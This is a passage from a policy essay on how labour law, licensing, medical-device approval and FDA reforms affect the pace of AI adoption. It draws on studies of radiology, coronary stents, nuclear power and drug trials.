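Firms dismiss few people compared with the number of prescriptions a clinic refills, so an hour of a manager's time for each dismissal hardly affects productivity. SB 947 also doesn't stop a company from replacing its staff with AI. A companion law, SB 951, only requires a company that lays people off because of automation to name the jobs and the technology in the notice it must already give, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

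### Docks and trucks

Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts have much stronger protection, through a contract rather than a statute. After a three-day strike in October 2024, their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, won a six-year agreement that runs until 30 September 2030. It forbids fully automated equipment and requires port operators to add workers when they bring in certain semi-automated cranes. Even if the technology improves, these limits will stay in place until the agreement expires unless the union agrees to change them.

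The ban on automation at East Coast ports may do less harm than it appears to. McKinsey's *The future of automated ports* (2018) found that automation cut ports' operating costs by 15 to 35 percent but also reduced their productivity by 7 to 15 percent. Better AI might improve on those results. West Coast ports have been free to automate since 2008 under a different union's contract, but only a few terminals have automated much. Many operators who could have automated decided against it, at least with the machines of the time.

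A rule can effectively require a human worker even if nobody meant it to protect jobs. Federal law doesn't outright require a driver in the cab of a self-driving truck, but the driver of a stopped truck must get out and set up warning triangles, which is impossible with no one aboard. The company Aurora asked to use flashing lights on the cab instead. The federal regulator refused in December 2024, then granted a temporary waiver in October 2025.

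*ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank that favours lighter rules, lists other examples. Pilots must carry a medical certificate, and cars must have foot-operated brakes. In January 2018, General Motors asked the regulator for an exemption for a self-driving car. The regulator took 15 months to seek public comment, and the company withdrew the request in 2020 before receiving a decision.

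State law varies more. Texas let Aurora begin driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025. California barred heavy autonomous trucks from its roads, but since 2025 it has been replacing the ban with permits that first require a safety driver on board. Within weeks of starting in Texas, Aurora put an observer, who didn't drive, back in the driver's seat. The state had not required one, but the truck's manufacturer, PACCAR, had asked for one.

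### Does strict dismissal law slow new technology?

In much of Europe, an employer who wants to replace workers with AI has to justify the dismissals, consult the staff and pay compensation. In theory, this could either slow automation or speed it up. To see how it could slow it, suppose a clerk costs $60,000 a year, an AI system that can do the job costs $20,000 a year, and dismissing the clerk costs $100,000. The employer would save $40,000 a year and need two and a half years to recover the cost of the dismissal. If the clerk will retire in two years, waiting is cheaper.

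Once the clerk retires, the same law favors the software, because hiring a replacement would risk another $100,000 bill later. Strict dismissal law should therefore delay the automation of occupied jobs and encourage the automation of vacant ones.

The best American evidence comes from a 2007 study by Autor, Kerr and Kugler, who compared states whose courts began to allow lawsuits over unfair dismissal at different times from the 1970s on. After such a change, fewer workers moved in and out of jobs and firms invested more in capital. Yet the firms' overall efficiency seems to have fallen, perhaps because they could not easily reorganise around their new machines.

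Comparisons between countries support the same conclusion, though countries differ in many ways besides dismissal law. Bartelsman, Gautier and de Wind found in 2016 that risky, innovative industries are smaller where dismissal is expensive. Their explanation is that a company trying something uncertain wants to be able to shrink if it fails. However, Acemoglu and Restrepo found in 2022 that countries with ageing workforces, where middle-aged factory workers are scarce, adopt more robots. Their study concerns scarce labour rather than dismissal law, so it supports only one step of the opposing argument, that costly labour encourages automation. Germany protects workers far more than the United States does and has about 45 percent more robots per factory worker, but it also has a large car industry, and car makers buy robots in every country.

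In 2018, Alesina, Battisti and Zeira proposed a way to reconcile such findings. They argued that labour rules raise the cost of low-skilled workers most. In countries with strict rules, they found more advanced technology in low-skilled industries and less in high-skilled ones. If that pattern holds for AI, strict labour law would encourage warehouses to automate but slow the adoption of AI in law firms and banks.

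All of this evidence predates modern AI, and the slowing effect is probably more important for AI than for earlier technology. Robots are expensive, so a firm's decision to buy one depends heavily on the price of labour. AI software is cheap by comparison, and most of the expense of adopting it lies in rearranging the work and moving people, which dismissal law makes harder. Strict dismissal law seems likely to slow the use of AI in existing firms by some years in the worst cases, and hardly at all in new firms, which have nobody to dismiss. How fast AI spreads may then depend on how easily new firms can take business from old ones.

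### Why radiologists are still busy

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better within five years. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology. Radiologists earned an average of $520,000, about 48 percent more than in 2015, Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress. Licensing is an obvious possible reason for the continued demand for radiologists, but there are several others.

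Some rules do limit the work AI may do in medicine. State law reserves medical diagnosis to licensed doctors, and a 1992 federal law requires a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram. The FDA has authorised most image-reading software only to assist a radiologist, though companies mostly asked for nothing more. Fear of lawsuits adds to these limits. In a 2025 study, Bernstein and colleagues gave mock jurors a case in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. About 56 percent sided with the patient when no AI was involved, and 73 percent did when an AI had spotted the bleed and the radiologist had overruled it. A radiologist who expects jurors to react this way will recheck whatever the AI marks, which uses up some of the time it saves.

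Rules requiring radiologists to check AI's work affect only the part of their job spent reading images. A study at three hospitals in Vancouver, published in 2013, found that radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time this way. They spent the rest talking to other doctors, performing procedures, supervising and teaching. If AI read every image and nobody checked, a radiologist with that schedule could handle 1 / 0.64, or about 1.56, times as much work. If the law required her to check each image, and checking took a quarter of the usual reading time, she could handle 1 / (0.64 + 0.09), or about 1.37, times as much. On those assumptions, abolishing mandatory review would raise output by 14 percent. The gain would be much larger for a radiologist who reads scans from home all day.

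Demand for scans has also grown, because an older population needs more of them and doctors order more when reading them becomes quicker and cheaper. This explains why radiologists' pay rose, since a rule that only kept unneeded radiologists employed would be unlikely to raise it.

Payment rules also matter because Medicare pays for a clinician's work on each case, while most of the cost of AI is in building it. A hospital that reads a scan without a radiologist may lose the fee for reading it. In July 2026, Medicare proposed a separate category for software that performs a clinical service, starting with 21 billing codes, including one for predicting fractures from CT scans. If the proposal takes effect, the company with the bone-scan software could charge for the clinical service its software performs, not only for making radiologists' work easier.

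The technology also had limits. Yu, Mohajer and Eng reviewed 86 image-reading algorithms in 2022 and found that 81 percent did worse on scans from a new hospital than on the scans their developers had used. Current models may well generalise better, but hospitals remember the older ones they bought.

Adding a human does not reliably correct the errors either. In a 2023 experiment, Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The AI alone was more accurate than about two thirds of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, because they gave the AI too little weight. The researchers concluded that it would usually be better to give each case to either the AI or a radiologist than to both. A rule that a human must read every scan forbids leaving any of them to the AI alone.

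In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. In a trial there of about 80,000 women, AI picked out the low-risk images, which then went to one radiologist instead of two. The reading workload fell by 44 percent, and the radiologists found more cancers. American clinics normally use one reader, so the same saving would require leaving some images unread by any doctor, which the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992 does not allow.

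## When does regulation speed up adoption?

Approval takes time, but it can persuade people to use a product they would otherwise avoid. Suppose ten companies sell software that claims to predict hip fractures from an ordinary chest X-ray. Because the fractures happen years later, a hospital can't easily tell which programs work, and a cautious one may buy none. Economists call this problem a market for lemons, and defenders of licensing see it among doctors too. If hospitals trust a regulator's test, a program that works may reach more patients even though it goes on sale later.

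Required trials also produce information that other people use. The company pays the whole cost of a trial, while rivals, doctors and researchers share the benefit, so without a requirement companies would probably run too few. If companies could sell drugs without testing them, researchers would have fewer old trials with which to validate endpoints such as bone density, and AI models would have less human data to learn from. These benefits depend on companies sharing their trial data.

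### What must be true

Suppose a product could sell for ten years before something better replaces it, and testing takes two of those years. Testing then increases the product's total use only if it raises yearly use by more than a quarter, because 10 / 8 = 1.25. If AI makes products obsolete after four years, the same test has to more than double yearly use. Faster progress therefore weakens the claim that approval speeds up adoption, unless testing gets faster too. A test that reduces total use can still be worthwhile if it protects patients from bad products.

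For required testing to speed up adoption, buyers also have to pay attention to the results. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues for independent certification of AI systems, but concedes that many buyers decide on price, convenience, speed or brand. Where buyers do care about certification, a private certifier might earn their trust without a law that keeps untested products off the market. Regulation contributes only the trust that private certification would not have created.

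An experiment on AI products gives the trust argument mixed support. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) asked people to do tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews, and let them hand each decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them bad. When participants could see each system's accuracy, though not the quality of its data, they avoided most of the bad systems and made better decisions, but they didn't use AI more often. Even participants who saw all the information gave only about 58 percent of their decisions to systems that were right 90 percent of the time. These results may not apply to institutional buyers, such as hospitals with purchasing committees.

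### Coronary stents in Europe and the United States

The best evidence on real buyers comes from coronary stents, mesh tubes that hold open a narrowed heart artery. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) uses monthly prices and sales at 372 American and 416 European hospitals from 2004 to 2013. Both regions required evidence that a stent was safe, but the FDA also required large trials of how well it worked, while Europe accepted smaller ones. European doctors could choose from an average of 39 stents, compared with 11 for American doctors. The stents that eventually reached America were available in Europe ten months earlier.

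European hospitals could already buy stents that were still in American trials. Grennan and Town compared hospitals' use of these stents with their use of stents whose makers were not running such trials. Doctors seemed about equally unsure of the two groups at first. Over time, use of the stents in American trials rose and became steadier, while use of the others did neither. The most likely explanation is that European doctors were learning from the American results.

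The researchers then estimated how much doctors disliked uncertainty and used that estimate to predict what would happen with more or less testing. The table shows their estimates for patients whose arteries doctors had examined for possible treatment. The last column is the average loss when a chosen stent turns out worse than the doctor expected.

| Testing before sale | Patients who get a stent | Loss per stent |
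|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | $1,096 |
| European rules | 24.0% | $560 |
| European rules plus 6 months of trials | 26.4% | $429 |
| Plus 18 months | 29.0% | $292 |
| Plus 30 months | 30.3% | $221 |

Basic testing roughly doubles the use of stents, and each further month of trials adds less. Grennan and Town weighed this gain against the delay, trial costs of $1.6 million a month, and the loss of products that companies would no longer find worth testing. They found that the best policy was to require 16 to 17 months of trials beyond the European requirements, which would have raised the total benefit from stents in Europe, to patients and companies together, by about 4 to 6 percent. The American rules were statistically indistinguishable from this policy.

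European doctors were willing to use these stents on the lighter evidence, so much of the American lag counts as regulatory delay. Yet the estimates suggest that the delay was worthwhile, partly because American patients could get an older stent while they waited. When Grennan and Town removed all the existing stents from their model, the best length of extra trials fell to 7 or 8 months. A new product for an untreatable disease should therefore face a shorter wait than one for a disease that already has many treatments.

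Europe also benefited from the extra trials that America required. If America had dropped them, the benefit from stents in Europe would have fallen by an estimated 6.4 percent. The estimated gain from tightening Europe's own rules shrinks to between 1 and 3 percent after accounting for what Europe already learned from American trials, and at the lower estimate the true gain could easily be zero.

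These estimates are a poor guide to the effects of abolishing approval, because both regions tested for safety. The figure for no testing is an extrapolation that assumes companies wouldn't respond by running their own trials. Stents are also unusual because the specialists who implant them follow trial results closely. The study takes the supply of inventions as given, so it leaves out devices that nobody starts to develop because approval is too expensive. Rogers found large increases in innovation when the FDA relaxed its device rules. The study's conclusion is the opposite of Peltzman's on the 1962 drug law, but both could be right because they cover different products and periods.

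### When testing is too weak

The Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device placed in the womb, shows what can happen when a medical device needs no approval. A.H. Robins began selling it in 1971 without having to prove anything to the FDA. The company advertised a pregnancy rate of 1.1 percent, based on a study in which one of the device's inventors followed 640 women for an average of less than six months. About two million American women used it. The true pregnancy rate was several times higher, and the device's string could carry bacteria into the womb, causing infections that left some women infertile and killed others. Robins stopped American sales in 1974, and Congress passed the first comprehensive law on medical devices in 1976.

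It is harder to say how often lighter rules let such products through. Grennan and Town describe an FDA review of 12 devices approved in Europe but not in the United States. Four had seriously harmed patients, and the other eight would not have met the FDA's standard for effectiveness. But the FDA chose those 12 cases to defend its rules. Boston Consulting Group looked at devices sold in both regions and found no difference in recalls.

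One accident can also hold back products that had nothing to do with it. In September 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died four days after researchers at the University of Pennsylvania gave him an experimental gene therapy. The FDA found that the team had treated him even though his ammonia level exceeded the trial's limit, and had not promptly reported serious side effects in earlier patients. The agency halted the university's gene therapy trials, and investors left the field. The FDA did not approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until 2017. Better supervision might have saved Gelsinger's life and prevented several years of delay. The accident explains only part of the wait, though, because the early methods also worked badly and children in a later French trial developed leukaemia.

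Medical implants are one example. After jaw implants containing Teflon failed in many patients and their maker went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon. Suppliers then became reluctant to sell to makers of other implants. Galasso and Luo estimated that implant patenting fell by 35 percent when it looked as though liability might widen (cited in Gans, 2024, *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*). The FDA had cleared the jaw implant through its 510(k) process, so having an approval process was not enough to prevent this.

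An accident doesn't always damage a whole technology in this way. In October 2023 a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the service the following year, but Cruise's rival Waymo kept expanding. Passengers and regulators could tell the two companies apart. An accident probably does the most damage to a whole technology when people can't tell the good products from the bad.

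### Two kinds of mistake

A regulator can approve a bad product or delay a good one. People harmed by an approved product can often identify it, so they can sue, talk to reporters and testify to Congress. When a patient dies while a useful drug is still in trials, her death is usually recorded as caused by the disease, and her family may never learn that the drug existed. The loss is even harder to see when a company abandons a drug before applying for approval.

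Officials have a personal reason to be too cautious. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA, said in 1974 that he knew of no case in which a congressional committee had investigated the agency for failing to approve a drug. But patients can draw attention to delays when they know what they are waiting for, as they did during the AIDS epidemic. In October 1988, activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency soon loosened its rules for serious diseases.

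Because of this bias, complaints and scandals mainly reveal one kind of mistake, so they are a poor way to judge how strict rules should be. But the bias doesn't prove that every rule is too strict, since the stent study found American requirements close to the best level.

### How the best amount of testing changes

The right amount of testing depends partly on how likely a product is to work before anyone tests it. Suppose a treatment will be useful for ten years. If it works, it saves 100 lives a year. If it doesn't, it costs 100 lives a year, because patients give up something better. Each year of testing catches half of the remaining bad products, and good ones always pass. If p is the chance that the treatment works and t is the number of years of testing, the expected number of lives saved is

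100 × (10 − t) × [p − (1 − p) / 2ᵗ]

| Chance that it works | No testing | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 225 | 300 | **306** |
| 70% | 400 | 495 | **500** | 464 |
| 80% | 600 | **630** | 600 | 543 |
| 90% | **800** | 765 | 700 | 621 |

The best amount of testing falls from three years to none as the chance of success rises from 50 to 90 percent. In the stent study, when Grennan and Town halved the initial uncertainty about a new stent's quality, the best length of extra trials also fell, from 16 or 17 months to between 1 and 5.

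If AI designs better drugs, regulators should eventually ask for less evidence about each one. They would first need good reason to believe the drugs are better, and four successes in ten Phase II trials are not enough. The right amount of testing also depends on how much harm a bad treatment could do. If a bad treatment caused 1,000 deaths a year instead of 100, three years of testing would be best even for a treatment with a 90 percent chance of working.

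### When damage is hard to undo

The example assumes that someone can test a product before people use it widely. Some harms from AI may appear only after wide adoption, when it is difficult to reverse. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) gives the example of schools that adopt language models, learn that the models harm students, and can't get rid of them. The paper uses a mathematical model to study how fast an economy should adopt this kind of technology.

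In the model, every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may be dangerous. If it is, a disaster will eventually reveal this, and some sectors that have switched will be stuck with the damage. Each year without a disaster makes danger less likely. A sector should switch when

gain from switching now > μ × λ × η × loss if stuck

where μ is the current chance that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate at which a real danger would reveal itself, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The loss includes all future damage, with later years counting for less.

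Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20 percent chance that the new technology is dangerous. If it is, disaster occurs at a rate of 5 percent a year, and a sector using the technology then has a 50 percent chance of being unable to give it up. Twenty years without a disaster reduce the chance of danger to about 8 percent, and 40 years to about 3 percent. The safest sectors switch first, and the others follow at an increasing pace. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 percent.

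Faster improvement justifies slower adoption because the damage grows with the technology's abilities. The model discounts the future at 4 percent a year, so a permanent loss that grows by 2.6 percent a year has a present value of 1 / (0.04 − 0.026), or about 71, times its first-year amount. If the loss grows by 3.8 percent a year, the multiple is 500. The future benefits also become very large, but a short delay loses only a small part of them.

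In this model, companies adopt too early because other people bear some of the damage. The ideal remedy is a separate tax for each sector, but regulators rarely know enough to set one. A simpler policy lets low-risk sectors adopt freely and makes high-risk ones wait. For example, regulators might let AI schedule hospital appointments long before they let it prescribe drugs.

The result depends on several assumptions. Damage must exceed what the new technology produces, and in the example it is one to five times as large. With smaller damage the result reverses, and faster improvement justifies faster adoption. If sectors could always switch back, there would be no reason to wait. The model also assumes that the technology doesn't grow faster than the discount rate, so with a rate of 4 percent it can't describe an economy growing by 10 or 30 percent a year because of AI. It fits the bone-scan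 software poorly too, since a hospital can usually switch a program off. Acemoglu and Lensman call the paper a first attempt and advise caution.

The main dispute is over how people learn about danger. In the model, time alone reveals it, however few sectors use the technology. Gans argues that many harms, such as the effect of AI on students' motivation, appear only in real use, so waiting teaches little. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and, if harmful, also does damage of 3 in each. Without learning, it is worth trying only if the chance of harm is below 33 percent. Suppose instead that using it in the first period reveals any harm, and people can then stop. If the second period counts for 0.9 of the first and μ is the chance of harm, trying it pays when

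1 − 3μ + 0.9(1 − μ) > 0

so the limit rises to about 49 percent. When adoption can't be reversed, Gans finds that an optimistic regulator should still hold back, while a pessimistic one may allow a little use in order to learn. His practical advice, in Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, is to run more small-scale experiments rather than pause development.

In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), Koh and Sanguanmoo model learning about a technology both as time passes and as people use it. They recommend a cap on how fast a company can expand the technology, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. They prove that this gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company knows, assuming that expansion is irreversible and that the company is more willing to take risks than society is. Utah's AI prescribing pilots, in which doctors check fewer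 cases as the software is shown to be reliable, work in roughly this way.

Some companies would adopt AI gradually even without any rule. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm that expects better AI soon and finds that it can be rational to run a pilot now and postpone commitments that would be expensive to reverse.

Using a product doesn't always teach people how good it is. Grennan and Town found that European doctors learned almost nothing about a stent's quality from ordinary use, because nobody systematically linked the stents to patients' later outcomes. If ordinary use had taught them as much as a trial, at no extra cost, the best policy would have required no trials beyond the European ones, and the total benefit from stents would have been 15 to 18 percent higher.

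## How quickly can the rules be changed or avoided?

The delays described so far would shrink if governments relaxed their rules or people found ways around them. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, expect strong pressure to do both. They ask whether AI that can do most human work would cause explosive growth, which they define as world output growing by at least 30 percent in a year. They take regulation seriously as an obstacle, but think it is unlikely to prevent such growth.

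One argument that restrictions on AI would be hard to sustain is that the gains from allowing it could be very large. If AI could multiply output many times over, governments would have a strong reason to allow it, and companies would have a strong reason to get round any ban. A country that held back would also worry about rivals with better AI and stronger armies. Restrictions would therefore have to hold across most of the world for decades. Enforcing them would get harder as better software and cheaper chips lowered the cost of training a capable model.

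For these reasons, Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI rules to work more like nuclear arms control than nuclear power regulation. Governments cooperate to limit nuclear weapons, but imperfectly, and the weapons have spread anyway. The comparison helps their case less than it seems to, because even imperfect control probably delayed that spread by decades. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today, partly because many countries never wanted them.

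One historical example is Britain's attempt to keep the machines of the Industrial Revolution to itself. From the 1780s to the 1840s, British law restricted the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery. People smuggled machines and blueprints out, and workers left anyway. Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in an English cotton mill, sailed for America in 1789 and built spinning machines there from memory. Parliament eventually repealed the bans.

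The British ban was aimed at foreigners, who broke no law of their own country by using the technology. Rules on medicines and licensed work are harder to evade because they apply at home, to hospitals and companies that are easy to find. A hospital that let unlicensed software prescribe would risk its insurance and its licence, however cheap the software was. Individuals can evade such rules more easily. In the 1980s, AIDS patients formed buyers' clubs to import unapproved drugs, and in 1988 the FDA began allowing people to import small amounts for their own use. But most patients get their medicine from a pharmacy and want an insurer to pay for it.

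Erdil and Besiroglu's conclusion is also compatible with long delays. They accept that regulation may postpone AI's effects, and doubt only that it could keep growth near its historical rate for several decades. They are also considering the whole world, and world output could surge because some countries adopted AI freely while patients in others were still waiting for its benefits.

### Nuclear power and supersonic flight

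The two technologies Amodei considers over-regulated are a good test of the argument, because American rules on both stayed strict for decades even though some people would have gained from relaxing them.

American utilities ordered many reactors in the early 1970s. Safety requirements then grew, construction took longer, and the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 turned many people against nuclear power. No reactor ordered between 1975 and 2000 went into service. The next reactors to be ordered and completed, two units at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, started commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, years late and at more than twice the original budget.

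Regulation explains only part of this history. Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that the cost of a reactor's containment building had more than doubled since 1976, and that safety rules caused only some of the increase. Demand for electricity also grew more slowly than utilities expected, and coal was cheap. France, which had little fuel of its own, built more than 50 reactors in about 25 years and gets around two thirds of its electricity from them. As Erdil and Besiroglu would predict, a government that badly wanted nuclear power could have it.

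American nuclear policy has begun to change. In 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to speed up licensing, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. By then, demand for electricity was rising again, and 46 years had passed since the Three Mile Island accident.

The ban on supersonic flight over land lasted even longer. In June 2025, 52 years after the Federal Aviation Administration imposed it, Trump ordered the agency to replace it with a noise limit. The ban had a real purpose. When the government flew supersonic jets over Oklahoma City for six months in 1964, about a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with the noise. The gains from lifting the ban were uncertain. Concorde could fly supersonically over the Atlantic, yet only two airlines bought it. But the ban gave companies little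 reason to design quieter supersonic aircraft.

Erdil and Besiroglu could reply that neither technology offered gains close to those they expect from AI. Americans spend somewhat less than 2 percent of national income on electricity, so even if nuclear power had halved the price, the direct gain would have been under 1 percent of national income. This is a good reply for AI as a whole, but governments rarely regulate products and work that broadly. A state decides whether software may renew prescriptions, and an agency decides how many trials a drug needs. The gain from any one of these decisions may well be smaller than the gain from cheap electricity, so the pressure to change each rule may be no stronger than it was for nuclear power.

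### Many small winners, a few large losers

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a change in the rules would save 100 million patients $20 a year each and cost 50,000 professionals $20,000 a year each. In total, patients would gain $2 billion a year and professionals would lose $1 billion. Few patients would write to a legislator about $20, but the professionals would gladly pay an association to protect their $20,000.

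The history of nurse practitioners fits this pattern. The first American training programme opened in 1965, and sixty years later only a little over half of states let nurse practitioners work fully independently of doctors. Medical associations have fought such independence state by state.

Rules sometimes change despite organised opposition. Congress deregulated American airlines in 1978 although most of the large airlines had objected. The reformers had good evidence, because airlines that flew only within California or Texas were exempt from federal price control and charged about half as much as other airlines for similar distances. Uber instead started in San Francisco in 2010 without a taxi licence, kept operating after regulators ordered it to stop, and had many loyal customers by the time California legalised such services in 2013. Each passenger gained only a little, but Uber collected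 part of that gain as revenue and could spend it on lobbying.

Rules on software that gives advice look easier to loosen than rules on drugs. Chatbot makers are in a position similar to Uber's. Many people already ask chatbots about symptoms and legal problems, and a legislature that tried to stop them would annoy a lot of voters. A new medicine can't win customers before it is approved, so few people will miss it if it is delayed. If Utah's prescribing pilots produce good evidence about patients' health, they could strengthen the case for looser rules, as the Californian airlines did.

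### What the FDA has changed

The FDA announced many reforms under Marty Makary, its commissioner from April 2025 to May 2026, and the health department added others after he left. The table shows roughly how much time each reform could save on a typical drug if it worked perfectly. The estimates use IQVIA's figure of 17 months for the gaps between trials.

| Reform | What it would shorten | Most it could save |
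|---|---|---|
| Expedited IND pilot | Preparation for the first human trial | 6 to 12 months, by the FDA's estimate |
| Real-time trials | Gaps between trials | About 17 months |
| One large trial instead of two | Phase III | Little, if the two would have run side by side |
| Priority vouchers | FDA review | 8 to 11 months |
| AI for reviewers | FDA review | Part of the same 8 to 11 months |

The real-time trials began in April 2026 with two cancer studies. Normally, hospitals send their data to the company, which analyses it and reports to the FDA much later. In these studies, the company and the FDA agree on which signals to track, such as a shrinking tumour, and software sends them to the FDA as they occur. The FDA had already received and validated signals from AstraZeneca's Phase II lymphoma trial, so the technology evidently works. Amgen was still choosing hospitals for its early trial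 in lung cancer.

Jeremy Walsh, then the agency's chief AI officer, estimated that this approach could cut total trial duration by 20 to 40 percent, according to The Decoder's *FDA bets on AI and cloud monitoring for clinical trials*. That seems too high. IQVIA's figures imply about 96 months from the first volunteer to the application, so Walsh's range would mean saving 19 to 38 months. Removing every gap between trials would save only 17 months. To reach the top of the range, the FDA would have to cut another 21 months from the trials themselves, where most of the time is spent recruiting and following patients. The range would be more plausible if Makary were right that 45 percent of the total is dead time, but the evidence for that is thin.

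Real-time data also can't remove the parts of a gap that don't involve regulators. If dealing with regulators takes about a quarter of the gap, as one company told the Tufts researchers, real-time data could save at most about four months, or 4 percent. Walsh's other estimate, of "months, if not years", in Bloomberg Law's *FDA Plans to Speed Up Drug Trials With Real-Time Data, AI* (2026), is more plausible at its lower end.

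Acting on results as they arrive also creates a statistical problem. A 5 percent risk of a false positive applies to a single look at the data. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 that if researchers stop at the first positive result, the risk rises to 14 percent with five looks and 19 percent with ten. Statisticians can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each look, but the company and the FDA have to agree on the rules before the trial starts.

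For now, the scheme adds work because companies must still submit their data in the usual way, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA unveils plan for real-time review of clinical trial data*. The FDA planned to choose participants for a larger pilot in August 2026, but it does not appear to have announced any. Companies and academics had asked the agency to clarify the pilot's objectives and set specific measures of success, according to RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*.

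Operation TrialBlazer, the health department's plan to bring early trials back to the United States, is even newer. Its main FDA project is a pilot for investigational new drug (IND) applications, which companies file before testing a drug in people. In the pilot, a company works with a research institution that advises on each part of the application, and the FDA comments on the parts as they arrive instead of waiting for all of them. Mondaq's *The Race For Clinical Trials* reports that the agency has suggested clearer requirements at this stage could save 6 to 12 months. The legal standards stay the same, according to Mondaq's *FDA Opens Applications For New Pilot To Shorten Drug Approval Times*, so any saving has to come from better preparation.

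The FDA (2026) accepted applications for the pilot until 30 October. In November the acting commissioner reported significant interest, according to RAPS's *Acting FDA commissioner touts strong interest in early-stage trial pilot*, but we can't infer from this whether any trial will start sooner. In *HHS plan to speed drug research won’t remove ‘self-inflicted’ delays* (Bilodeau, 2026), Francisco Beca of QuantHealth says that faster regulation does not guarantee scientific success and that companies often design their trials badly. Beca has a commercial interest in this view because QuantHealth sells AI for designing trials, but the Tufts interviews suggest the same.

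A programme called SURPASS could eventually save more time than any of these, because it aims to reduce the number of patients that trials need. It comes from ARPA-H, the health department's agency for ambitious research. BioSpace's *US government launches AI-driven programs to overhaul clinical trials* describes plans to simulate trials before they begin and to rely less on large control groups. One way to rely less on them is for several drugs to share a control group. If five drugs for the same disease each needed 400 patients on the drug and 400 on placebo, separate trials would need 4,000 people, while trials with one shared placebo group would need 2,400. The RECOVERY trial of COVID-19 treatments shared its comparison group in this way. SURPASS is still being planned, and Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *ARPA-H To Expedite Clinical Trials With SURPASS And Other AI Related Programs* (2026)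 gives 30 November 2026 as the deadline for teams to submit summaries of their proposals.

### Vouchers, single trials and AI reviewers

The priority vouchers have produced the clearest results. Makary launched them in June 2025 to cut the review of selected drugs from the usual 10 to 12 months to one or two. By November 2026 the FDA had approved 12 of the 22 drugs that received vouchers, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton*. But the agency had awarded no new vouchers since Makary left, and Reuters reported that it had quietly shelved the programme, though the FDA says the work is continuing. Drugs still in the programme may return to the standard timetable, according to Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews*.

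The approvals are weak evidence that the FDA could review every drug in two months, because the agency picked a small number of drugs and may have taken reviewers away from other drugs. Peter Stein, a former head of its Office of New Drugs, called the timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*. Political appointees also oversaw the decisions, which led Democrats in Congress and outside lawyers to question whether the programme met the agency's own standards.

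Makary's biggest change to the evidence the FDA requires came in February 2026. He and Vinay Prasad, who then ran the agency's centre for vaccines and gene therapies, announced in a two-page journal article that most approvals would by default need only one pivotal trial, the kind meant to prove a drug's benefit. Companies had usually needed two. The change would probably save more money than time, because companies often run both trials at once. It was also less radical than it sounded, because the FDA had already relied on a single pivotal trial for 37 percent of the uses it approved for new drugs between 2005 and 2012 (Downing and colleagues, 2014).

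Relying on one trial instead of two makes it more likely that a useless drug gets approved. By the usual standard, such a drug has a 1 in 40 chance of appearing to work in one trial, but only a 1 in 1,600 chance of appearing to work in two. The risk also depends on how many of the drugs being tested work. If half of the drugs in Phase III work and a trial detects 90 percent of those, about 3 percent of the drugs that pass a single trial would be useless. If only a tenth work, 20 percent would be. A single trial is therefore a more sensible default if AI raises the share of Phase III drugs that work.

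The share of FDA staff who regularly use generative AI rose from about 1 percent in early 2025 to over 80 percent by April 2026, and in early tests some administrative tasks went from ten days to 20 minutes, according to The Decoder. The agency's tool, Elsa, summarises and drafts documents. Employees told CNN in 2025 that it regularly made up studies, so a careful reviewer has to check its output. The agency does not appear to have published figures on whether using AI shortens reviews.

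### Who will keep the promises?

The agency has fewer people to carry out these reforms than it had at the start of 2025. That April, the health department cut about 3,500 FDA jobs, roughly a sixth of the workforce. It said the cuts would spare reviewers, but they removed people who supported the reviewers' work. Makary later said annual savings of at least $120 million would help pay for rehiring up to 3,000 scientists. That comes to $40,000 a year per scientist, so most of the money would have to come from elsewhere. It is hard to tell how much the cuts have slowed ordinary reviews.

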